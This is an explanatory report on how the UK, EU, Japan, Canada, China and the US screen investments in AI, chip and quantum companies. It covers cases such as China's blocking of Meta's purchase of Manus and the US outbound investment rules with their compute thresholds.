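After a full review, ministers can make a final order, which imposes conditions on a deal, prohibits it or unwinds it. They made nine in 2025–26, down from 17 the year before. The only prohibition stopped a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, a British graphene company.

In 2025, UK ministers let an American-owned buyer acquire Oxford Nanoscience, which makes the ultra-cold equipment that many quantum computers need. As a condition, the buyer had to keep making and supplying the equipment from the UK. This requirement mainly protects British laboratories' access to the equipment and has little to do with espionage.

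Reviews of chip deals have covered patents and know-how as well as shares. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026) announced a final order in August over technology that the Norwegian company Lace Lithography was acquiring from the University of Birmingham. The technology was atom-beam lithography, which uses beams of atoms to make advanced chips. A university that licenses or sells a promising patent can therefore face the same review system as a defence contractor selling its shares.

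A forced sale may lead to another review. In November 2024, ministers ordered a Chinese-controlled owner to sell its 80.2% stake in Future Technology Devices International, a Scottish chip designer. In July 2026, they made another final order, on Willow Vision's purchase of an 80.2% stake, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026).

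European buyers also face conditions. An order allowing Airbus to buy the British cybersecurity company Ultra Cyber took effect on 2 December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government imposes conditions on Airbus acquisition* (2026) reports that the order's conditions cover security, corporate governance and continued service to government customers.

### Whether British decisions are predictable

The government says it wants to protect national security while keeping investment flowing, and treats all buyers alike regardless of origin. Its annual figures partly support both claims. Ministers reviewed 1,220 notifications in 2025–26 and called in 4.4% of them. Buyers associated with the UK featured in 52% of call-ins, those associated with China in 30% and those associated with the United States in 23%. A deal can count under more than one country. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to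 NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* reports that the government has also rejected a parliamentary committee's call for a fast track for allied investors. It has therefore declined, so far, to copy the American Known Investor Program.

In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary for the London defence research institute RUSI, Dan Spacie accepts that the call-in rate has barely moved in three years but argues that it is uncertain what ministers will want Britain to control. Orders such as the one on Oxford Nanoscience protect domestic supply as well as secrets, and the choice of which supplies to protect depends on politics. Some departments have been courting Chinese investment while others treat China as a lasting strategic challenge, and political concern about dependence on American technology has grown since President Trump's re-election.

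In the government's consultation, 78% of respondents said they understood what makes a call-in or final order more likely, up from 63% in 2023. This is weak evidence against Spacie, because only 36 people or organisations answered through the online portal, and 39% of them were law firms, which advise on these rules for a living.

I think Spacie is right about individual cases.

A buyer can infer from the call-in rate that its deal will probably go through, but not whether it is one of the few that ministers will want to examine. Past decisions offer limited help because the government has to publish a notice only when it makes a final order. In 2025–26 it issued 60 call-in notices and only nine final orders, so outsiders learned little about most of the deals it called in. Publishing anonymised reasons for clearing such deals would help buyers without revealing confidential information.

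### The European Union's new minimum

EU member states run their own screening systems, and the EU sets rules for how they cooperate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* replaces the 2019 rules. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028.

From then on, every member state must have a screening system. This changes little, because all 27 already have one. Cyprus was the last to introduce its system, in April 2026, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). The bigger change is a common list of companies in which foreign investors need approval before they complete a deal. The list includes makers of dual-use and military goods, certain critical infrastructure and financial firms, and companies working on chips, quantum technology or certain kinds of AI.

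For quantum technology, the regulation covers any technology or know-how related to computing, communications or sensing. The AI category is narrower and has two parts:

- general-purpose AI models, and systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications
- general-purpose models that the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, and systems based on those models.

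The shopper-counting firm would probably fall outside this minimum if it had built its own simple model. A start-up building a product on a leading language model could fall inside it, because the second category includes systems based on such models. Britain, by contrast, is moving to exclude many companies that license AI from others. National authorities will have to decide how much adaptation makes a product a new AI system, and their answers may differ.

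The rules apply when an investment gives a foreign investor effective participation in a company's management or control. They also cover purchases by an EU subsidiary that a foreign investor controls, so a foreign buyer cannot avoid review by investing through its Dutch or Irish subsidiary. Purely financial investments are exempt, and states do not have to screen new facilities that a foreign company builds for itself. Each state can set its own voting thresholds, so the fund with 8% and an observer seat might have to file in one country and not in another.

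### How EU states share cases

A state must finish its initial review within 45 calendar days of a complete filing. If it then opens an in-depth investigation, national law sets the time limit.

In some cases, a member state reviewing a deal must notify the other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It must do so within 15 days of the filing if the investor is controlled by a foreign government, is under EU sanctions, or has a record of blocked deals or serious breaches of conditions. For other investors, the duty applies mainly when the state opens an in-depth investigation and the target takes part in a listed EU programme or belongs to a group with a subsidiary in another member state. The deadline is then 45 days from the filing.

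Other states have 20 days from the notification to comment, and the Commission has 30 days to give an opinion. If a state shares a case on day 15, the Commission's opinion could therefore arrive by day 45, when the initial review ends. If the state shares it on day 45, the opinion may not arrive until day 75, and the state must normally wait for it before deciding. Requests for more information can extend either timeline.

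The state reviewing the deal makes the final decision, and neither the Commission nor another state can veto the deal. The reviewing state must still give "due consideration" to the comments and any opinion, meet the objectors if they ask, and explain any disagreement within seven days of its decision taking effect. If Germany feared that a quantum company's new owner would cut off supplies to German laboratories, it could press the company's home state to impose conditions but could not impose them itself.

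Investment screening differs between EU countries because the EU treaties leave national security to national governments. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* expects substantial differences to remain. However, under the regulation, a state can prohibit a deal only if conditions or other laws cannot deal with the risk, and it must give the parties a hearing first.

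### Japan's law of May 2026

Japan screens investment under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In designated sectors, a foreign investor must generally file before acquiring 1% of a listed company or any shares in an unlisted one, although many passive investors qualify for exemptions. In *US-Japan Cooperation in a Changing Investment Environment*, Walters lists semiconductor equipment, advanced electronic components and cybersecurity among these sectors. The list has no entry for AI or quantum technology as such, so coverage depends on what a company makes or sells.

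Japan's parliament amended the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act on 29 May 2026, and the government promulgated the amendment on 5 June. In *The Act Partially Amending the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act*, the Ministry of Finance says the amendment aims to respond to risky investments and attract more useful ones. Japan wants to raise its stock of foreign direct investment from ¥58.5 trillion in 2025 to ¥150 trillion by the end of 2030, so it has good reason to avoid deterring investors.

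The amendment extends the law to certain indirect purchases. Suppose a Dutch holding company owns a Japanese maker of chip equipment, and a foreign fund buys the Dutch company. The old law generally did not cover this deal because the shares in the Japanese company do not change hands, but the amended law does. Baker McKenzie's *Japan* (2026) puts the threshold at 50% or more of the holding company's votes, while Walters says more than 50%. The difference matters for an equal joint venture, and Paul Hastings expects forthcoming Cabinet Orders to set the precise figure.

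The law also covers people and companies inside Japan who invest on behalf of a foreign party. It sets out a procedure for agreeing conditions, which investors can propose themselves. If a deal did not require advance filing, officials will still be able to demand reports and, if a security risk emerges, order the investor to sell. An investor in an AI company outside the designated sectors would therefore avoid the initial filing, but the government could still intervene later. Most of these changes take effect by June 2027.

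The Japan Foreign Investment Committee first met on 29 June 2026 under the new interagency arrangement. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) reported that the finance ministry and the National Security Secretariat would jointly chair the committee. Comparisons with CFIUS can mislead because the arrangement, as Paul Hastings describes it, is a formal duty to consult rather than a separate agency. The finance ministry and the ministry responsible for the sector still make the decisions, and Paul Hastings says they must seek other ministers' views only where they consider it necessary.

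Japan blocked a purchase by a fund from a friendly country without needing the new powers. Mondaq's *Japan Blocks Foreign Acquisition on National Security Grounds, Signaling Increased Scrutiny* reports that the government stopped the South Korean private equity firm MBK Partners from buying Makino Milling, a machine tool maker. It was only the second deal Japan had blocked under the act.

### Canada's review of sensitive technology

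Under the Investment Canada Act, the government can review almost any foreign investment on national security grounds, whatever its value and even if the investor takes only a minority stake. The government's guidelines list sensitive technologies that attract closer attention, including AI and quantum science. Since March 2025, the guidelines have also listed economic security as a factor in reviews, including whether a deal would tie a Canadian business too closely to a foreign state's economy.

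A foreign buyer taking control of a Canadian business has usually had until 30 days after the deal closes to file with the government. A fund buying an 8% stake would have no general duty to file, but the government could review its investment for up to five years unless it filed voluntarily. Amendments passed in 2024 would require investors in certain sectors to file before closing, including some minority investors who gain board rights and access to confidential technical information. That duty depends on regulations naming the sectors.

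Canada's industry minister runs the review with the public safety minister, and it can last 200 days, or longer if the investor agrees. The minister can accept binding commitments from the investor, but the cabinet decides whether to block a deal or order a sale. The cabinet can also close a business that a foreign company set up rather than bought. In June 2025, the government ordered the Canadian subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, to stop operating.

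### The regimes compared

| | Main trigger | Are AI and quantum named? | Time allowed | Who decides | Challenge in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | More than 25% of a company in a listed sector; ministers can call in other deals | Yes, both | 30 working days, then 30 plus 45 if called in | Cabinet Office ministers | Judicial review; penalties can be appealed |
| **European Union, from January 2028** | Effective participation in management or control; states set thresholds | Yes, all quantum technology but only some AI | 45 days for the initial review; national law sets the rest | The member state where the target is based | Every state must provide an effective judicial remedy |
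| **Japan** | 1% of a listed company or any share of an unlisted one, in designated sectors | Not as separate sectors in Walters's list | 30 days, often shortened, extendable to five months | Finance ministry and the ministry for the sector | Administrative review and court action |
| **Canada** | Almost any foreign investment | Yes, in guidelines | Up to 200 days, or longer by agreement | Ministers, with the cabinet making final orders | Judicial review |
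| **United States** | Foreign control, or certain rights in a sensitive business | Mainly through export control lists | Up to 120 days per filing | CFIUS clears; the President prohibits | Courts cannot review the President's decision to prohibit |

Judicial review gives companies limited protection in the United Kingdom. Judges consider whether ministers acted lawfully and fairly, but give them wide latitude in deciding what endangers the country. In November 2024, the High Court dismissed a challenge by the investment firm LetterOne, which ministers had ordered to sell the broadband company Upp because LetterOne's owners had links to Russia.

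## China's review of technology deals and AI services

Chinese law makes the result of a security review final, whereas a buyer rejected by British ministers can take them to court. Chinese officials also need not publish their reasons. In 2026, they used this review twice to stop deals in which both the buyer and the seller had their headquarters outside China.

### Three ways to stop a deal

| | Who decides | What triggers it | Are reasons published? |
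|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign investment security review** | An office at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top economic planning agency | Foreign control of a business in a sensitive field, or any foreign investment in defence | No |
| **Merger review** | The State Administration for Market Regulation | Mainly the companies' turnover | Yes, for bans and conditional approvals |
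| **Technology export catalogue** | The Ministry of Commerce, which draws up the list with the Ministry of Science and Technology | The transfer abroad of a listed technology | The list is public, but individual licence decisions are not |

Of China's reviews, the security review is the most similar to CFIUS. Investors must file before completing a deal it covers, as the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). The sensitive fields include "key technologies" and important information technology, neither of which is defined further. An investor has control if it owns more than half of a company or can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The fund in the earlier examples, with its 8% stake and observer seat, would probably not have to file unless it had such influence.

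The review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, about 21 weeks in all, and officials can extend the last stage. The parties can change or withdraw their plan during the review, and the office can approve a deal with conditions.

Merger review is meant to protect competition, but it can also stop a deal through delay. Intel dropped its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor in August 2023 because it could not get regulatory approval in time. China published no decision, but news agencies reported that its approval was the one missing.

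The export catalogue sorts technologies into three classes. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and must register contracts for the rest.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as research and coding. Engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version, and a related Singapore company later became its public developer. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees, none of them in China, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

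Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced the purchase at the end of that month. It did not disclose the price, which the Wall Street Journal put at more than $2 billion, according to Fortune (2025). On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta replied in March that the deal was legal and that it expected a good outcome.

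The NDRC's security review office issued the decision on 27 April. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes a one-line statement that prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw, but did not name Meta.

The office has not explained how Chinese law reaches the sale of a Singapore company to an American one. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for Chambers reconstructs the argument like this:

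1. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly".
2. The decision refers to the Manus "project" and not to a company. The product, technology and team that began in Beijing can therefore count as one continuing Chinese project, whatever company holds them.
3. Meta's purchase gave a foreign investor control of that project, so it was an indirect foreign investment in China.

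The second step is the weak one because, if the staff had left and the business ran from Singapore, it is hard to say what remained in China for Meta to invest in. The decision does not list the people, assets or data that made up the project, so other founders cannot tell how strong a connection to China has to be to trigger a review, or whether that connection weakens over time.

The commerce ministry's other possible grounds remain untested. The export catalogue then in force had an entry that covered some AI, but it covered speech technology and AI interfaces only in products designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. The public record does not show that Manus's technology fell within that entry.

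Officials called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March. Reuters, cited by Quartz, reported that the two men could not leave the country. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Chambers, described guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Both news organisations relied on unnamed sources. Officials probably discouraged the men from travelling, but the legal force of the restriction is unknown. The two men's former employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office.

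By April, Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products, according to The Decoder. The separation took months. On 11 August, Manus's *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that the company would soon be independent again. Manus would delete the data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the day Meta acquired the company, and those users could save a copy and restore it two days later. The note did not mention the technology inside Meta's products or how many engineers would return. China had reversed the acquisition without bringing the business back to China. Manus told users that it stores its data in the United States and Singapore.

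### SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics business

In October 2025 the Swiss engineering group ABB agreed to sell its robotics division to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, for $5.375 billion. The division had about 7,000 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024. The companies needed approval from China, the United States and the European Union.

SoftBank received notice on 4 November 2026 that the same NDRC office had prohibited the acquisition in China, and ABB confirmed this the next day. Both companies said they were still discussing the transaction, but neither explained what the order meant for the global sale (EconoTimes, *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China*, 2026). In mid-November, Zulauf (2026), in *China blockiert Milliardenverkauf*, still described the collapse of the sale as a possibility.

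Nobody has given an official reason. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NDRC feared data from robots in China could leave the country and help train AI models, including those of OpenAI, in which SoftBank is a major investor. *Beijing Reportedly Feared Chinese Robot Data Could End Up Training OpenAI's Models* (Tiarsmith, 2026) relays this account. The Financial Times also reported that the NDRC would not approve the purchase of the division as a whole, which goes further than the two companies have confirmed.

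The reported motive is plausible because factory robots can record movements, forces and camera images. This data is useful for training AI to handle objects and could reveal how a Chinese manufacturer makes its products. But the office could have addressed that risk by clearing the deal on condition that the data stayed in China. Outsiders do not know whether it offered such terms, or whether it had other aims, such as helping Chinese robot makers.

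SoftBank could in principle buy everything except the Chinese operations. It would then get much less, because China is the world's largest market for industrial robots.

### Leaving China, or owning a business there

The Manus decision shows that a founder cannot rely on a new headquarters to escape Chinese review. China has since tightened the rules on leaving. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* describes outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July, about a year after Manus moved. They require founders who exchange Chinese technology for shares in a Singapore company to comply with the export catalogue. Officials can also review the investment itself on security grounds, and the penalties include fines and forced disposal of the shares.

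On 16 October the government proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, lists core models trained on key sensitive national data among the prohibited technologies. The restricted technologies include some designs for stacked AI chips. The draft would also prohibit the export of AI that writes malicious code and restrict the export of AI that helps find software flaws.

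EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the tests for large models include training compute of 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten place in certain assessments. The draft does not specify which rankings count, so a company could become subject to the controls because a website updated its rankings.

What matters is whether the technology itself leaves China. The commerce ministry's spokesperson set out how this would work in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

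- A company can let foreign customers use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence.
- Installing the model on servers abroad is an export. If the servers belong to the company's own cloud, it can get an automatic licence, which officials intend to grant almost at once.
- Publishing a restricted AI technology as open source also qualifies for an automatic licence. Technology that is already public is outside the controls.

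Researchers at Chinese laboratories have asked whether training a model on a foreign company's servers abroad would count, according to Reuters.

Public comments closed on 15 November, but the registration duty applied from the day of the announcement. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires exporters to register before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, and also if a foreign party takes ownership or control of the technology's Chinese owner. Transfers already under way are included. A founder in Manus's position would now have to check these rules when moving the technology and again when selling the company, and would find it far easier to sell access to foreign customers than to sell the business.

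ABB's difficulty was different, because it had never been a Chinese company. Any group with a sensitive Chinese subsidiary may need Beijing's approval to sell the division that owns it. This is fairly normal, since CFIUS has the same power over American subsidiaries and Japan's amended law will cover some such sales.

Whether a deal closes before China decides makes a large difference. SoftBank had not closed its deal when the refusal came, so ABB still owned the division and had nothing to unwind. Meta had closed, and Manus spent months separating from it. A seller can make Chinese clearance a condition of completion and settle in the contract who bears the loss if clearance is refused. It would also help the parties to agree beforehand whether the buyer must take the rest of the business without the Chinese part, and to check whether that part could run on its own data and software.

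### Registering an AI service

A company that offers generative AI to the public in China faces a separate check, whoever owns it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures that took effect in August 2023. They require services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. In practice, these requirements cover public chatbots. They do not cover tools that companies use only internally or services that people in China cannot use.

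The developer applies through the regulator's provincial office. It submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own safety tests. An app that simply calls a registered model goes through a shorter local registration.

A national standards committee set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard followed in November 2025. The 2024 document required the following:

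- **Training data:** people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% acceptable.
- **Answers:** the model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers are acceptable.
- **Refusals:** the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should not answer.
- **Excessive refusals:** it refuses no more than 5% of a similar sample of permitted questions.

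The document listed 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The questions that a model was expected to answer had to cover China's political system and history, so a developer could not pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. These tests mostly check what a model will say, whereas the British institute's tests measured hacking ability.

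The same document required developers who built on another company's model to choose a registered one, which kept unregistered foreign models out of public services.

### Foreign chips

China also limits which chips its AI companies use, although much of the evidence is unofficial. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. That November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The government had not published this guidance, so a supplier could not check its terms or tell how long it would last.

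### A mirror of American practice?

Chinese officials and lawyers present these controls as ordinary. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted by Global Times, points out that the United States, the EU and Japan all manage technology exports. *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026), written for CTILS by a partner at a Shanghai-based law firm, describes parts of the system as both mirroring and responding to foreign rules that apply across borders.

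China's review of deals closely resembles that of the United States. CFIUS acted on the purchase of Musical.ly, the American app that became part of TikTok, almost three years after the deal, and it acted more than five years after the deal in the Jupiter case. The United States also restricts its own investors' funding of Chinese AI companies and the sale of advanced chips to China. American courts cannot overturn a President's decision to prohibit a deal.

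The American and Chinese procedures are less alike. The US orders on Jupiter and HieFo named the parties, and the Treasury published a short account of the risks. Since a court ruling in 2014, buyers facing a presidential ban have had a right to see the unclassified evidence against them. TikTok lost its case at the Supreme Court in 2025, but the court explained its reasons. That case concerned an act of Congress, not a CFIUS decision, so the comparison slightly favors the United States. Still, Meta and SoftBank had no comparable legal recourse in China.

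Others see a broader political purpose. The Decoder reports that observers took the Manus order as a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The timing alone is weak evidence, since the commerce ministry had announced its assessment in January. Better support comes from the lawyer writing for Chambers, who is broadly sympathetic to the decision and describes it as protection for China's AI industry and a signal to founders that they cannot simply sell what they built with Chinese resources.

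China's export lists show a more openly political use of trade powers. In July 2026 the EU put several Chinese companies under sanctions over Russia, and within about 24 hours China's commerce ministry added 14 European organisations to its control list, according to CTILS. That speed makes it hard to believe the listings resulted from 14 separate security assessments. American officials also mix security with commercial bargaining, as the U.S. Steel case suggests. But the United States has no equivalent of China's registration system for chatbots, which requires developers to show the government how their models answer political questions before the public can use them.

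## Limits on investing in foreign AI and quantum companies

Outbound investment rules restrict what a country's own investors may fund abroad. The United States has had such a rule since 2 January 2025, and it is run by the Treasury, which also chairs CFIUS. CFIUS can clear a deal, but the outbound rule has no clearance procedure and does not offer advisory opinions (Nixon Peabody, 2024). The Treasury Secretary can exempt individual deals. Otherwise, investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, allowed if they report it, or allowed without a report.

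The programme targets know-how as well as money. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) refers to the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment. The 2023 executive order behind the programme listed several, including managerial help, access to talent networks and easier access to further financing. For instance, a partner at a Californian venture firm might help a Chinese start-up find a chief engineer and its first foreign customers.

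### Who and what the rule covers

The rule applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States, whatever their citizenship. An American parent company must report certain deals by its foreign subsidiaries and take all reasonable steps to prevent banned ones. An American executive at a foreign fund must not knowingly direct a banned deal, but the fund can still make it if the executive stays out of the decision.

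The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) restricts certain deals that target a "covered foreign person", which usually means a company or individual connected to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that carries out a listed activity in chips, quantum technology or AI. A holding company elsewhere can also qualify if such businesses account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating costs. For example, the rule would cover a Singapore company that earns 60% of its revenue from a quantum computer maker it owns in Hefei.

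Share purchases, convertible debt, joint ventures and new facilities in China can all count, as can loans that carry rights typical of a shareholder. There is no minimum percentage for a direct stake in a private company, so the 8% holding in the earlier CFIUS example would count, and so would a 0.1% holding with no board rights.

### The quantum activities

The rule bans investment in a covered foreign person that does any of the following:

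- develops a quantum computer, or produces critical components for one, such as a dilution refrigerator or a two-stage pulse tube cryocooler (both cool equipment to very low temperatures)
- develops or produces a quantum sensing platform designed or intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use
- develops or produces a quantum network or communication system designed or intended to link quantum computers so as to increase their power, to provide secure communications, or to serve a military, intelligence or mass surveillance purpose.

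Investments in the listed quantum activities are prohibited, not just reportable. The ban has no minimum number of qubits, so it covers a laboratory spin-off with a ten-qubit prototype. It would not cover a company that makes quantum sensors only for hospitals.

### The AI thresholds

For AI, the rule's limits depend on both a system's purpose and the computing power used to train it. The rule bans investment in a developer if its AI system is designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or if the developer intends the system for any of those uses, even if it also has civilian uses. Where neither ban applies, investors must report a deal if the system is designed partly for one of those uses, or if the developer intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots.

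The compute tests apply regardless of the system's purpose. LexBlog lists the thresholds for a ban, including a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the small pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes:

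6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| Training compute | Consequence | The 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ | Investor must report the deal | 63 times the threshold |
| More than 10²⁴, mainly on biological sequences | Ban | Above the number, but the test does not apply to a model trained on ordinary text |
| More than 10²⁵ | Ban | 37% below the threshold |

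An American could therefore invest in the developer and report the deal, assuming no other ban applied. The estimate covers only the main training run. If later training, such as reinforcement learning, added another 60%, the model would cross the threshold for a ban.

Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold can also affect existing investors. Suppose a fund buys a convertible note, a loan it can later exchange for shares, when the developer's largest model is at 6.3 × 10²⁴. Converting the note is a separate transaction under the rule, so if the developer has since trained a model above 10²⁵, the fund may be unable to take its shares.

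These thresholds quickly became outdated. The model in the example has roughly the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which anyone could download from April 2024, months before the Treasury finished the rule. The reporting threshold is even lower, and a model with 7 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

The threshold for a ban, by contrast, was too high to cover DeepSeek's V3, one of the strongest Chinese models when it came out in December 2024. V3 used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula. On compute alone, an investment in DeepSeek would only have been reportable. A compute threshold is easy to check, but it misses developers who get more capability from each operation, and export controls on chips give Chinese developers a strong reason to do that.

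### What investors must know, and what they risk

An investor breaks the rule only if it knew, or had reason to know, the relevant facts. The Treasury considers what the investor could have found out through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", including the questions it asked, the contractual assurances it sought, the databases it checked and any warning signs, such as a start-up's refusal to say how it trained its model. Deliberately avoiding questions does not protect an investor. An investor must report an ordinary notifiable deal within 30 days of completion. If it learns only after completion that a deal was covered, it must tell the Treasury within 30 days of learning this.

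The main exceptions are for passive investors. Americans can generally buy publicly traded shares and mutual funds. They can also put up to $2 million into a foreign fund as a limited partner, or more if the fund agrees by contract not to use their money for covered deals. Buying out all the Chinese owners of a business can also be exempt, because the business is then no longer covered.

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the deal or about $378,000 (adjusted for inflation in 2025), whichever is greater. Wilful violations can lead to prison, and the Treasury can force an investor to sell a banned holding.

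The first penalty under the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program was for failing to report a small, legal investment. A Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai developer of AI for robots, in April 2025, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the amount invested. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment* (2026) dates the penalty to July 2026, three months before the announcement. The Treasury found the deal through routine monitoring and did not explain how it set the fine, according to 方 (2026), in *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*.

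### The COINS Act and the October proposal

Until December 2025 the programme was based on an executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) put the programme into statute when it became law on 18 December. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the act extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela for as long as it remains under the Maduro regime. By October 2026 the Treasury considered that Venezuela no longer met that condition.

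The act also adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing. The existing rule already bans investment in makers of certain very powerful supercomputers, and Pillsbury finds it unclear what "high-performance computing" adds to that. The Treasury can extend the programme to further technologies after consulting Congress and the public. According to Latham & Watkins, the act also requires the Treasury to set up a way for investors to get confidential feedback on whether a planned deal is banned, and lets the President impose sanctions on certain people and companies connected to China's defence or surveillance industries. The feedback process would partly fill the gap that Nixon Peabody identified.

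On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the act. For AI, they would remove the compute thresholds and the option of reporting a deal instead of abandoning it. They would bar Americans from making a covered investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. The draft calls these "super intelligence systems" because President Trump renamed AI by executive order in September (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). The name is misleading because, by Rhodium Group's interpretation in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots and self-driving cars. A Chinese carmaker that writes its own driver-assistance software could therefore be off limits.

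Rhodium Group says the Treasury made the change because it recognized that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. DeepSeek's V3 supports that reasoning, but the Treasury had an alternative to a flat ban that didn't require a better threshold. It could have kept requiring investors to report their investments in ordinary AI companies, which would have shown it where American money was going.

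Quantum technology changes less. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) notes that nearly all covered quantum deals are already banned. The other main changes in the draft are these:

- Biotechnology becomes a banned sector, including brain-computer interfaces and the use of biological systems to make medicines.
- A reportable deal becomes a banned one if the target is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
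- American executives at foreign companies must personally report any notifiable deal that they knowingly direct.
- A company counts as Chinese if a Chinese person can direct its management, or if its main business activities are in China, wherever it has its formal headquarters.

Rhodium Group connects the last change to Manus, the AI company that moved from Beijing to Singapore. The American venture firm Benchmark had invested in Manus before Meta bought it, and the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing that investment once the company had moved. Beijing had the same problem with Manus, and both governments responded by giving less weight to the company's formal address.

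Reports differ on whether the draft rule exempts small deals. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the rule would apply only to deals above $50,000, while *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (Inside BCI, 2026) finds no exemption for small direct investments. Public comments close on 7 December. The act requires final regulations by 13 March 2027, and the current rule stays in force until they take effect. The final regulations would not be retroactive, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

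### The European Union, South Korea and Taiwan

The EU has asked for information before deciding whether to restrict investments abroad. In a recommendation of 15 January 2025, the European Commission asked member states to review their investors' deals outside the EU in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to the start of 2021. The recommendation covers acquisitions, joint ventures, new facilities, venture capital and transfers of assets such as patents, and asks for full reports by 30 June 2026. It names no target country, does not bind member states and bans no deals. A German fund could therefore make an investment in a Chinese quantum company that an American fund could not, unless German law or export controls prevented it.

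South Korea focuses on transfers of technology. Its industrial technology law lists "national core technologies", many of them in chips, displays and batteries. A company needs government approval to transfer one abroad if the state helped pay for its development, and must otherwise report the transfer in advance. These rules can affect a company that builds a factory in China using its own manufacturing process, but they largely don't apply to a Korean fund that only supplies cash.

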